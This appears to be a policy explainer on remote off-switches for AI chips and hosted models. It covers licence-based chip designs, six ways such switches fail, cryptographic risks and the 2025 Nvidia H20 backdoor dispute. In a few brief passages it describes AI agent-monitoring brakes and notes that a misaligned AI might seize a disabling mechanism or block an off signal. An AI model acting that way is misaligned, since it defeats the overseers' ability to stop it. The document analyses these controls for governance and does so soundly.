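# What buyers, developers and regulators need to know before trusting a remote off-switch for AI

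## What a remote off-switch is and how it could harm those who depend on it

A remote off-switch is any means of stopping AI chips, or an AI model that a company hosts, from a distance. Newspapers and legislators usually call it a "kill switch". AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and most of them are in large data centres. Governments and researchers want a switch so that they can halt a model that is causing serious harm, or stop chips that were smuggled to a forbidden buyer. But a company that buys chips with a switch in them, or builds its business on a model that somebody else can withdraw, takes on a new risk of losing something it depends on.

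Emergency shutdown systems are common in other industries. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji note that refineries and chemical plants have systems that halt a process when conditions turn dangerous. Much of the trouble with a remote off-switch for AI arises because, as they also note, the party with technical control of the switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

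### Two forms of switch

One form of remote off-switch is built into the chip, which works normally only while it has a valid operating licence. The licence is a digitally signed permission that lasts for a set time or a set amount of computation. When it runs out and no new one arrives, the chip stops or slows down. The authoriser, whoever holds the keys that allow chips to keep running, could be the manufacturer, a regulator or a group of states.

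Engineers call a device that stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission a dead man's switch. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a remote off-switch needs this design because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it, and so could block any message telling it to stop. If the chip needs permission to keep running, an owner who blocks messages also blocks the renewals, and the chip stops when its current permission expires. If a chip needs such a licence for all general use, the requirement is "effectively a remote off-switch", whereas a licence needed only for very large training runs does not affect everyday work.

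A region lock can have much the same effect as a remote off-switch. The chip must exchange timed messages with a trusted server to show that it is in a permitted place, and whoever runs the server can disable a particular chip by not replying to its messages.

The other form needs no special hardware. Most people use the leading models over the internet, so the company hosting a model can cut off their access. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told *Scientific American* (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, September 2026). The company may do this by choice or under government order. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw two models worldwide. The department lifted its controls 18 days later, according to dates given by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) and others. A bill called the AI Kill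 Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

Neither form of off-switch can recall a model whose weights are already public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and that anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The copy runs on somebody else's machines, so shutting down the developer's servers doesn't stop it. A chip licence could stop particular chips from running the copy, but it would also stop everything else on those chips, and copies on chips without the mechanism would keep running.

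A developer can also lose the ability to monitor or shut down a private copy of its model. According to Axios in *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a US appeals court in April that it has no visibility into its models and no kill switch for them once the Pentagon has deployed them in classified settings. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the case depended on whether the military could trust it.

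### From the 2024 proposals to 2026

The chip licence entered policy debate in early 2024, in two proposals published weeks apart. In January the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which proposed a hardened security module that would block a data-centre chip unless its software and operating licence were up to date. The most immediate use CNAS had in mind was enforcing US export controls. CNAS said the scheme needs no secret monitoring of users and no backdoor (a hidden, undocumented way to access or control a device). It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to do the technical work.

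*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) describes "hardware-based remote enforcement", in which a regulator would periodically renew each chip's authorisation and the chip's producer would administer the system. Sastry, Heim and colleagues were warier than CNAS. They wrote that such mechanisms bring security and privacy risks, could allow abuse of power, and may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

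By April 2026, nobody had built the chip version to a governance standard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms that month and rated both off-switches embedded in chips and remote disablement as "requires R&D", a grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still treated the CNAS licence as a 2024 proposal and reported that no single red button for AI exists.

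Axios did find emergency brakes in software, all of the hosted kind. At OpenAI, an automated monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's AI agents and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A product from Salesforce's MuleSoft can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account.

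### Signatures, firmware and attestation

Almost every technical check on a switch relies on digital signatures. The signer creates two matching keys, which are long numbers, then keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the holder of the private key and that the message hasn't changed since it was signed, because changing even one character makes the check fail.

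*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a licence design in which the authoriser holds the private key and the chip carries only the public one, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no secret with which to forge licences. A valid signature shows which key signed the licence and that nobody has altered the text since, but it cannot show that the signer had a good reason or that nobody had stolen the key.

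Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip. The maker can usually replace it with an update, and a well-designed chip checks the maker's signature before installing one. If the rule for when the chip should stop is in firmware, whoever can sign firmware can change what the switch does long after the sale.

An attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and state, such as which firmware version it is running. An outsider can check the signature without visiting the data centre. All of a device's attestations depend on one component and its key, known as the root of trust. Ansari reports that the root of trust on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, rests on keys fused into the chip at manufacture. Someone who obtained such a key could sign false statements that no outsider could tell from true ones.

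### Six ways a switch can backfire

A switch backfires if it harms people it was not meant to affect, or if it does not work when someone properly orders its use. Six failures are worth considering separately, because evidence that rules out one may be irrelevant to another.

*Wrongful shutdown* is use of the switch outside its stated purpose or against someone who broke no rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that hardware controls meant for safety could also be used to monitor legitimate research, suppress commercial competitors, or deny computing power for political reasons. It cites a 2024 analysis by Vipra, who considers this likely because surveillance tools tend to be used beyond their original purpose. This argument relies on other technologies, as no government has yet run a chip licence scheme that it could abuse.

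A switch can also do damage without being used, if it serves as a threat in a dispute. The clearest case so far concerns a hosted model. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its objections to the use of its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In a court filing quoted in March by The News, a Pakistani daily, the government argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" during military operations if it felt that its red lines were being crossed. Anthropic denied having the means. In September a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" manipulation of the model's design. A judge in California had ruled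 that a parallel designation, under a different rule, was illegal. Anthropic lost Defense Department work over fears of what it might do, so suspicion of a switch can hurt the supposed holder as well as the customer. The stakes are larger between states. Ansari calls concentrated power to disable chips a single point of geopolitical leverage that many governments will refuse to accept.

*Theft of the keys* in a licence scheme harms the regulator, because a thief with the authoriser's private key can issue unlimited valid licences and keep chips running that ought to stop. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key. Nobody could then renew a licence, and the chips would stay off for good. Petrie lists both attacks. Keeping backup copies guards against destruction but makes theft somewhat easier. If the stolen key can sign firmware, the thief may be able to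 rewrite the stopping rule itself.

In 2010, before the proposals for AI off-switches, Anderson and Fuloria warned in *Who controls the off switch?* that energy companies were about to install hundreds of millions of smart meters with a remote off switch. They called this "a significant new cybervulnerability". Sastry and colleagues raise the same concern about AI, and add that misaligned AI systems might themselves seize a disabling mechanism and use it against computing infrastructure.

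*Accidental shutdown* can happen without an attacker if the link between the chips and the authoriser is down for so long that licences lapse. Petrie proposes making each licence last for days and keeping a fallback, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. Petrie and colleagues also describe chips that must install a firmware update at regular intervals, say every three months, or stop working, just as they would without a licence.

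The damage depends on how much the switch shuts down. Cutting off one chip is a nuisance, but cutting off a data centre could stop services unrelated to the incident. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argue that mandated switches would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They may be right, but no working chip scheme exists, so nobody can measure how often accidents would happen.

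*Leakage of private data* can occur because a licensed chip has to communicate. At a minimum, it identifies itself when it requests renewal, and some schemes would have it report where it is or what it is computing. Developers guard such facts closely. Sastry and colleagues note that leading companies no longer disclose how much computing power went into their main models, and that cloud providers say little about the location and capacity of their large data centres. Petrie and colleagues write that a location check based on timing signals to a distant server usually reveals only which country a chip is in, while one using a nearby server could locate it very precisely. Hidden transmissions would be worse than overly detailed reports, so Petrie makes it a security goal that nobody can use the licence circuits to smuggle data out of the chip.

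Regulators most fear that a system will fail to stop when properly ordered. This could happen if someone forges a licence, a risk that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) singles out, or tampers with the hardware. CNAS conceded that the security features in commercial chips are not generally built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The order may also go to a company that does not control the system, or the company may hesitate. Vermeer told Hall that even where a switch is trivial to build, incentives are "just not aligned" to use it, because shutting down costs money and weakens a company's competitive position. Vermeer also thought that local shutdown was enough for the incidents seen so far, and that global shutdown was "almost impossible".

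### Who needs to know what

Six parties have a stake in these failures. The chip buyer may be a cloud company, a laboratory or a ministry. The chip maker designs the chip and signs its firmware. The model developer trains a model and often hosts it, and the developer's customers build their own work on it. The regulator wants the power to stop chips or models. The sixth party is the country where the chips are located, which may not be the regulator's own.

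One body can have several of these roles. In March 2026 the US government, as a customer, feared that Anthropic would switch a model off. In June, as a regulator, it issued an order that made Anthropic switch one off.

Buyers, developers and regulators need to know what a remote off-switch can do, who can use it, whether anyone has used it and why, and what would happen if someone used it wrongly. Lawmakers have not settled these questions. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it still unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

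| Party | What it fears most | What it most needs answered |
|---|---|---|
| Chip buyer | Chips it has paid for stop in a political quarrel or a network outage; its data leaks | Who can use the switch? What happens if someone uses it wrongly? |
| Chip maker | Buyers suspect hidden functions and go elsewhere; one stolen key exposes a whole product line | What can the switch do? Who can use it? |
| Model developer | An order to withdraw a model on disputed evidence; loss of trade secrets; customers who think it will switch them off | Has anyone used it, and why? What happens if someone uses it wrongly? |
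| Developer's customers | A service they rely on ends or changes without warning | Who can use it? What happens if someone uses it wrongly? |
| Regulator | Chips or models keep running after a lawful order; forged licences | What can the switch do? Has anyone used it, and why? |
| State where the chips sit | A foreign government disables hospitals, laboratories or defence systems | What can the switch do? Who can use it? |

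A regulator's question about how the off-switch has been used covers licences as well as shutdowns. If chips can run only under licence, the record of licences granted also shows which chips should be off.

The case in the last row of the table has already happened with hosted models. After Anthropic withdrew models in June, French politicians from most parties spoke of dependence on a foreign power that could unplug them. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argued that the order behind the withdrawal was not aimed at Europe, but accepted that one government's decision had been enough to take the models away from everyone.

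### Where the needs conflict

Regulators want an off-switch that nobody can resist. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes tamper-resistant location checks that are always on, so that a chip works only if it can prove where it is. Buyers want a switch that nobody can use against them, but any feature that lets an honest owner keep working through a wrongful shutdown may also help a dishonest owner work through a rightful one.

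A shorter licence lets a regulator stop a chip sooner but makes the chip more vulnerable to outages. Suppose a licence lasts seven days. A chip that has just renewed its licence can run for a week without a network connection, and a regulator who decides to stop that chip may have to wait a week. Petrie suggests licences that last for days. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a signal that must arrive every minute. On that schedule a regulator could stop a runaway system almost at once, but a two-minute fault at the authoriser would stop every chip that depends on it.

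A baseline ruleset is a set of computations that a chip always allows, even when its licence has lapsed. Petrie and colleagues liken it to a bill of rights for chip owners, because it limits the power of whoever issues the licences. They also explain why a regulator might object. It is hard to force owners to update the ruleset, so a loophole found after the chips have shipped could stay open for as long as the chips run.

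The two sides' interests also conflict over reporting. A regulator with more information can target the switch more narrowly, but that information can leak. Both sides want to prevent key theft and mistaken shutdowns, since a regulator that cuts off a hospital by mistake will soon lose its powers.

The regulator has another reason to take buyers' fears seriously. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Heim's 2024 observation that, even among allied countries, a remote off-switch could deter many buyers from chips that contain it. If they buy other chips, the regulator's switch will cover fewer of the chips in use.

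## How a chip that needs a renewed licence can be switched off

Petrie notes that a regulator can't rely on an "off" signal to stop a smuggled chip, because the chip could be in an unknown building, behind shielding and with no internet connection. Even in a known data centre, the owner can block the signal. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, point out that an AI model with broad access to its host computer might try to block it too.

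A regulator can switch off a chip whose licence expires by not renewing the licence, without having to find the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that allow a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers.

### The licence cycle

The most detailed design for a switch inside the chip is the one Petrie published in September 2025. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and repeats the same cycle:

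1. The block generates a random number 128 bits long.
2. A controller elsewhere on the chip collects the numbers from all the blocks, and the owner passes them to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
4. Each block uses the authoriser's public key to check the signature, and confirms that the licence matches the number it generated.
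5. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its stored allowance.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip can no longer compute properly.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, because the block generates a new number for each request and a licence works only with the number that the authoriser signed.

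Petrie estimates how likely a new number is to match one that already has a licence. The estimate assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. That makes 3.65 trillion licences, about a tenth of the 36 trillion printed in the paper. The correction slightly strengthens Petrie's conclusion. With 2¹²⁸ possible numbers, the chance of a match is about 1 in 10²⁶.

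### Why the design uses thousands of blocks

In most computer security, an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Petrie argues that many independent blocks give the defender the advantage, because anyone who wanted to use a locked chip would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control.

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each would need about 40,000 transistors, based on a published signature-checking circuit with about 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors per gate, rounded up. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

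Reliability is harder to judge. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout and that a flaw in them could stop a legitimate owner's chip. Petrie expects chip makers to control this risk as they do for the many other ready-made circuits they buy, which is plausible but untested.

Petrie's main security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, meaning 10,000 or more, so the design could meet this goal even if someone unlocked a handful. The second goal is to prevent anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work, secretly extract data or tamper with computations. Most of the protections in the paper serve the main goal. To keep the blocks from harming owners, Petrie relies largely on audits of the design and of sample chips, and on secure storage of the authoriser's keys.

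Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be. He mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options, and treats how they would decide as a separate subject. This is a large gap for a buyer, because an authoriser who refuses a licence for a bad reason is still using the blocks as designed, and the circuit cannot detect that the refusal is wrongful.

### What the owner would have to accept

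Every block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, so after even a brief power failure the owner loses whatever allowance was left and needs new licences to restart. The owner can't keep spare licences, because each one must match a random number that the block has only just generated. Long licences therefore protect an owner from network failures only while the power stays on. If a fault cut both the power and the network, a data centre would be idle until new licences arrived, even if its chips had renewed an hour earlier.

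Petrie also sketches a block that combines its own identity number with a counter in permanent memory instead of generating a random number, because outsiders find it hard to verify that a random number generator works properly. This variant might also help with restarts. The next number would be predictable, so an authoriser could sign a spare licence in advance. But a regulator who later wanted to stop the chip would have to wait for the spare to run out as well.

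Each request for licences also sends out about 10 kilobytes of data. That figure is roughly right for a chip with 1,000 blocks, but with 10,000 blocks the random numbers alone would come to 160 kilobytes. Petrie accepts that sending out this data may worry operators, especially those who keep their data centres disconnected from outside networks. Well-encrypted data looks like random numbers, so an owner can't rule out hidden messages by inspecting the traffic. One chip's requests could carry very little, but 100,000 chips each sending 10 kilobytes twice a day would send out about 2 gigabytes a day. Owners would need an audit of the chips' circuits to know that the numbers were random.

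Finally, the manufacturer fixes the authoriser's public key in the silicon. Petrie chose this to reduce the risk that someone sets the wrong key, by accident or on purpose, after manufacture. This gives a buyer some certainty that nobody can secretly transfer control of the chip to a different authoriser after the sale, but it also prevents an open transfer. If the authoriser's signing key leaks, or the buyer's government falls out with the authoriser, the chip will still accept only licences signed with that key. A manufacturer could build in several keys so that a number of authorities share control, but it would have to choose them before making the chip.

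### Licensing through firmware

A chip maker could add a licence requirement much sooner by changing the firmware of existing chips. Petrie (2024) describes a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. The licence is a small signed file that names one chip, has its own identification number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

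When the chip starts, the firmware looks in memory for an unused licence and checks its signature. It records the licence's number so that nobody can use it again, then counts down the cycles the licence allows and halts the chip at zero.

In April 2024, Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Makers could have the system running within a year of starting, even on chips they had already sold, whereas a hardware version would take two to four years. Petrie called these estimates rough because chip makers publish few details. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 already has the most important security features. The chip checks the maker's signature on firmware and prevents a return to older versions. The plan needs the maker's cooperation because the chip accepts only firmware that the maker has signed.

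An owner of such a chip would also lose any unused allowance at power-off, but could restart without a connection by using a stored licence. This weakens the switch, because an owner could stockpile licences and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they grant more.

The chip's memory may also limit how quickly a regulator can act. Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for securely recording used licences. If it could record 100 licences over five years, each would have to last about 18 days.

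Firmware licensing protects less well than security blocks against an owner who tampers with the hardware. It relies on a few existing protections that someone with the right equipment might defeat, although Petrie doubts that this would be easy to repeat on thousands of chips. Owners could also exploit a flaw in a single official firmware release indefinitely by never installing the fix.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the maker can replace it if the matching private key leaks. Petrie argues that chip makers probably should not decide who gets a licence, because refusing customers is bad publicity and this gives them a conflict of interest. But a maker that signs the firmware has at least as much power over the chip as the regulator that signs the licences.

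### A separate guarantee processor

Petrie and colleagues propose a third approach, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second, smaller processor, called the guarantee processor, sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and can monitor all the data and instructions going to and from the chip. For the strongest guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that this processor sit directly on the path that data must take, so it can also stop the flow.

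A guarantee processor could require a licence for some kinds of work and not others. The security blocks, as designed, can only lock or unlock the whole chip, and Petrie leaves licences for particular workloads to future research. The drawback of the guarantee processor's selectivity is that it has access to everything the owner computes. Petrie and Aarne propose checking the rules on the device, so that sensitive data need not leave it, and publishing the processor's design so that outsiders can look for backdoors.

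The enclosure can be built to disable the chip permanently if someone tries to open it. A buyer might well fear that a foreign government could trigger this from a distance, so Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and the disabling circuit completely separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to set them off remotely. A false alarm could still destroy an honest owner's chip. Petrie and Aarne say that false alarms should be rare, but this is a requirement for future designs, and they report no measured rate.

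Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to build guarantee processors into all leading chip designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A faster option is to replace a part that plugs into existing systems, such as the network interface controller, which connects the chip to the rest of the data centre. But an attacker may find it easier to separate an added part from the chip than a built-in processor.

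Ansari compares the two hardware designs. Security blocks provide redundancy, but they are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A guarantee processor is easier to protect physically, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much passing all of a chip's data through one would slow the chip. Ansari favours the guarantee processor for international agreements.

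| | Firmware licensing | Security blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the licence | The chip's existing firmware | Thousands of small circuits across the chip | A second processor in a sealed enclosure |
| Estimated time | Within a year, including chips already sold | Needs a new generation of chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years for new chips to displace old ones; sooner if retrofitted |
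| Who can change the rules after sale | The chip maker | Nobody | Parties named in advance, if enough of them approve |
| Main weakness | Relies on a few existing protections | Nobody can repair a broken signature method | One part whose failure affects the whole chip |

### How close these designs are to use

Ansari rates off-switches embedded in chips as "requires R&D", which means level 2 or 3 on the nine-level scale engineers use for a technology's maturity. Politically, Ansari rates remote disablement as "speculative", the lowest grade. Ansari expects that development would take several years, and that chips with such mechanisms would then need about four more years to spread widely enough. Citing recent surveys, Ma and Forzani wrote in July 2026 that hardware enforcement methods were still largely policy proposals. They prefer slowing a chip to shutting it down completely, but have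 tested their method only in simulation.

Some of the parts are already in commercial use. Ansari cites Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them, as a precedent for licensing hardware. Intel loses a sale if a customer bypasses the lock, but a governance switch has to withstand well-funded owners, possibly including states, who have the chips in their own buildings and a strong reason to keep them running. Nobody has shown that any of the three designs can do that.

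### The danger of fixed cryptography

All three designs fail if someone can forge the authoriser's signature. The private and public keys are mathematically related, and anyone who worked out the private key from the public one could forge licences as easily as someone who had stolen it. Honest owners would notice nothing, because a forged licence can only keep a chip running. But if the same weakness affected firmware signatures, an attacker with access to their chips could install firmware that stopped the chips or leaked data.

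Petrie's main design for the security blocks uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a common and well-studied method. Both the public key and the circuit that checks signatures are permanent.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a chipmaker can't avoid them by building the circuit more carefully. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. These newer methods are designed to resist quantum computers.

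Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect Petrie's design. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reactions to a related warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common method. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice, which didn't say so directly, that widely used 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. But *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reported that cryptographers thought the danger might be overstated. Petrie specifies ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method, but no particular curve, so even a confirmed weakness in 256-bit curves might not show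 whether the design is affected.

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA told operators of national security systems to prioritise equipment they cannot patch, and stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength. This advice is a problem for any design that fixes its cryptography in silicon, including security blocks, which can't be patched. If someone broke their signature method, the only complete remedy would be new chips. Ansari notes that secure hardware already on the market has the same limitation when its built-in cryptography becomes obsolete.

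A newer algorithm would help, but it might also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack, found with AI, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No product in use was affected, but a maker that had already built HAWK into its chips could not have removed it.

In November, Anthropic also shared a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind several NIST standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would take vastly more computation against the current standards than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so operators can replace any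 one method quickly.

The security blocks on a chip could fairly easily use a mix of methods. Petrie suggests giving different blocks different signature algorithms, some of them resistant to quantum computers, so that breaking one algorithm would leave the other blocks locked. Some blocks could instead share a secret key with the authoriser. Others could use no cryptography. Each of these would store 10,000 secret bits and accept a licence only if it supplied 50 bits that the block had picked at random.

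Unlike Petrie's main design, these alternatives store secrets on the chip, where a thief might extract them. Each licence for a block without cryptography also reveals part of that block's secret, so Petrie would issue those licences monthly instead of daily. This would delay a shutdown if these were the only blocks that still worked.

With firmware licensing or a guarantee processor, the maker can replace a weak algorithm through an update, but the chip must first check the update's signature. If the same weakness affects that check, an attacker could sign a false update. Petrie and Aarne would ideally protect the guarantee processor's updates with quantum-resistant signatures. A buyer considering either design would need to know which algorithm checks the updates and whether the maker can replace that algorithm too.

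## Checking that a chip contains only the declared off-switch

A buyer who knows how a declared off-switch works still can't be sure that the chip has no others. The buyer may want to check that a chip has no off-switch at all, that it has only the declared one, or that no later firmware update can add another. All three are harder to prove than the existence of a particular function. Somebody can prove that a chip has an off-switch just by using it to turn the chip off in front of witnesses.

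To show that a chip has no off-switch, testers must rule out every signal that might stop it. They can't do this by trying every possible signal. If a hidden circuit responds to one secret 128-bit number, a machine testing a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to get through them all. Testers would instead have to work out what every part of the chip does, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors. The chip also shares its board with other components. Petrie and Aarne note that these come from several manufacturers and that many have their own firmware, so even if the processor has no off-switch, a power controller on the same board could accept outside commands.

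Showing that a chip has only the declared switch can be even harder than showing that it has none. If a chip is supposed to have no switch, an auditor can treat any circuit that stops it on an outside command as suspicious. A chip that needs a licence to run is supposed to contain such a circuit, so the auditor must show that only a missing licence can trigger it. Petrie and Aarne also distinguish backdoors for secret surveillance or control, which threaten the owner, from hidden, deliberate weaknesses that let insiders escape the rules, which threaten the regulator. An audit designed to find one could miss the other.

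Inspecting today's firmware can't settle the claim about updates, because that claim concerns firmware that nobody has written yet. A buyer has to look at who can change the firmware and what limits them.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In 2025 China's internet regulator asked Nvidia to explain an alleged off-switch in its H20 chip. Nvidia said the chip had none. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits, but the US government blocked its sale in April 2025 before granting a waiver in July. Members of Congress had also proposed a Chip Security Act that would require exported chips to verify their location. On July 21 China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chip makers might have built in backdoors that let them control devices remotely.

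Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials, according to the English text in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The CAC alleged "serious security issues" without describing any. It also justified the summons by saying that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies mature.

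Those grounds concern what Nvidia could build, and they don't show that any H20 contained it. "Mature" was also too strong a word for switches built into the silicon, which Ansari still rated as needing research in April 2026. It was more accurate for firmware licensing.

Under Chinese law, a summons is neither a penalty nor a formal cybersecurity review, and Geopolitechs put the likely fine for a company at no more than 500,000 yuan. A review could have cost Nvidia far more. The US memory chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after the review began, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products.

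Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Chinese state media were not satisfied. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reported that People's Daily called for "convincing security proofs". Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television, claimed that Nvidia's chips could allow "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor.

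On August 5 Nvidia published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, addressed to the US government as much as to China's. Brodkin (2025), in *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch*, identifies David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, as the author. Reber denied that the company's chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and urged policymakers not to require them.

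Chinese authorities remained wary after the denial. A week later, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that they had been sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. In September, the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing and cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

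China probably had motives besides fear of a backdoor. Geopolitechs observed that Chinese scepticism about the H20 had grown after US officials called it a fourth-generation product and said that selling it could hold back Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker. If China wanted companies to buy domestic chips anyway, technical evidence that the H20 had no backdoor would not have reopened the market.

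In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that data-centre customers could install to watch for faults, overheating and wasted power. It would also estimate a chip's rough location from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia said the software could only read data and could not change how a chip worked. It promised to publish the code that runs on customers' machines, and again denied having kill switches.

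On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for non-US "neocloud" providers, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips to US export control auditors, and it already covers more than 100,000 processors. Fleet Intelligence is not an off-switch, but Nvidia made it compulsory for some customers within a year of offering it as an option, which is relevant to buyers worried about future updates.

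By then Nvidia had stopped selling these chips to China for other reasons. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Nvidia had halted shipments of its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China in the previous quarter. A Chinese analyst expected the H20s and H200s already in the country to sustain companies' current operations for another six to 12 months, so the chips' owners still have reason to care whether someone else can turn them off.

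### What evidence could have settled it

The CAC could have proved that the H20 had a remote off-switch by sending one chip a signal that made it stop and letting outside engineers repeat the test. Nvidia had no equivalent test to prove its denial. It could have offered circuit designs, firmware source code and an account of how it signs updates, but these are among its most valuable secrets and China has rival chip makers. US export rules might also have forbidden Nvidia from sharing them. Design files describe only the chip that Nvidia intended to make, so the CAC would also have had to check that the delivered chips matched them.

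Britain had already tried this kind of inspection with Huawei's telecoms equipment. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, which Huawei funded and British intelligence officials oversaw, examined the company's source code. In 2018 and 2019, after years of access to the code, the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. They also found many defects, which Britain's cybersecurity agency blamed on poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference.

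A laboratory acceptable to both governments could have carried out a more modest check of the H20 by comparing randomly chosen chips with confidential design files, examining the firmware and reporting only its conclusions. That would have made a hidden switch riskier for Nvidia to include and harder to conceal. It would not have proved that no such switch existed, and it would have provided little assurance about the next firmware update.

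### Nvidia's argument against any built-in switch

Reber's post went beyond the H20 to argue that no chip should have a built-in off-switch, even one that a government requires openly. The argument has four steps:

1. A built-in switch is a single point of failure.
2. Attackers will find it and use it.
3. Users cannot consent to it, because it is permanent and outside their control.
4. Therefore no chip should contain one.

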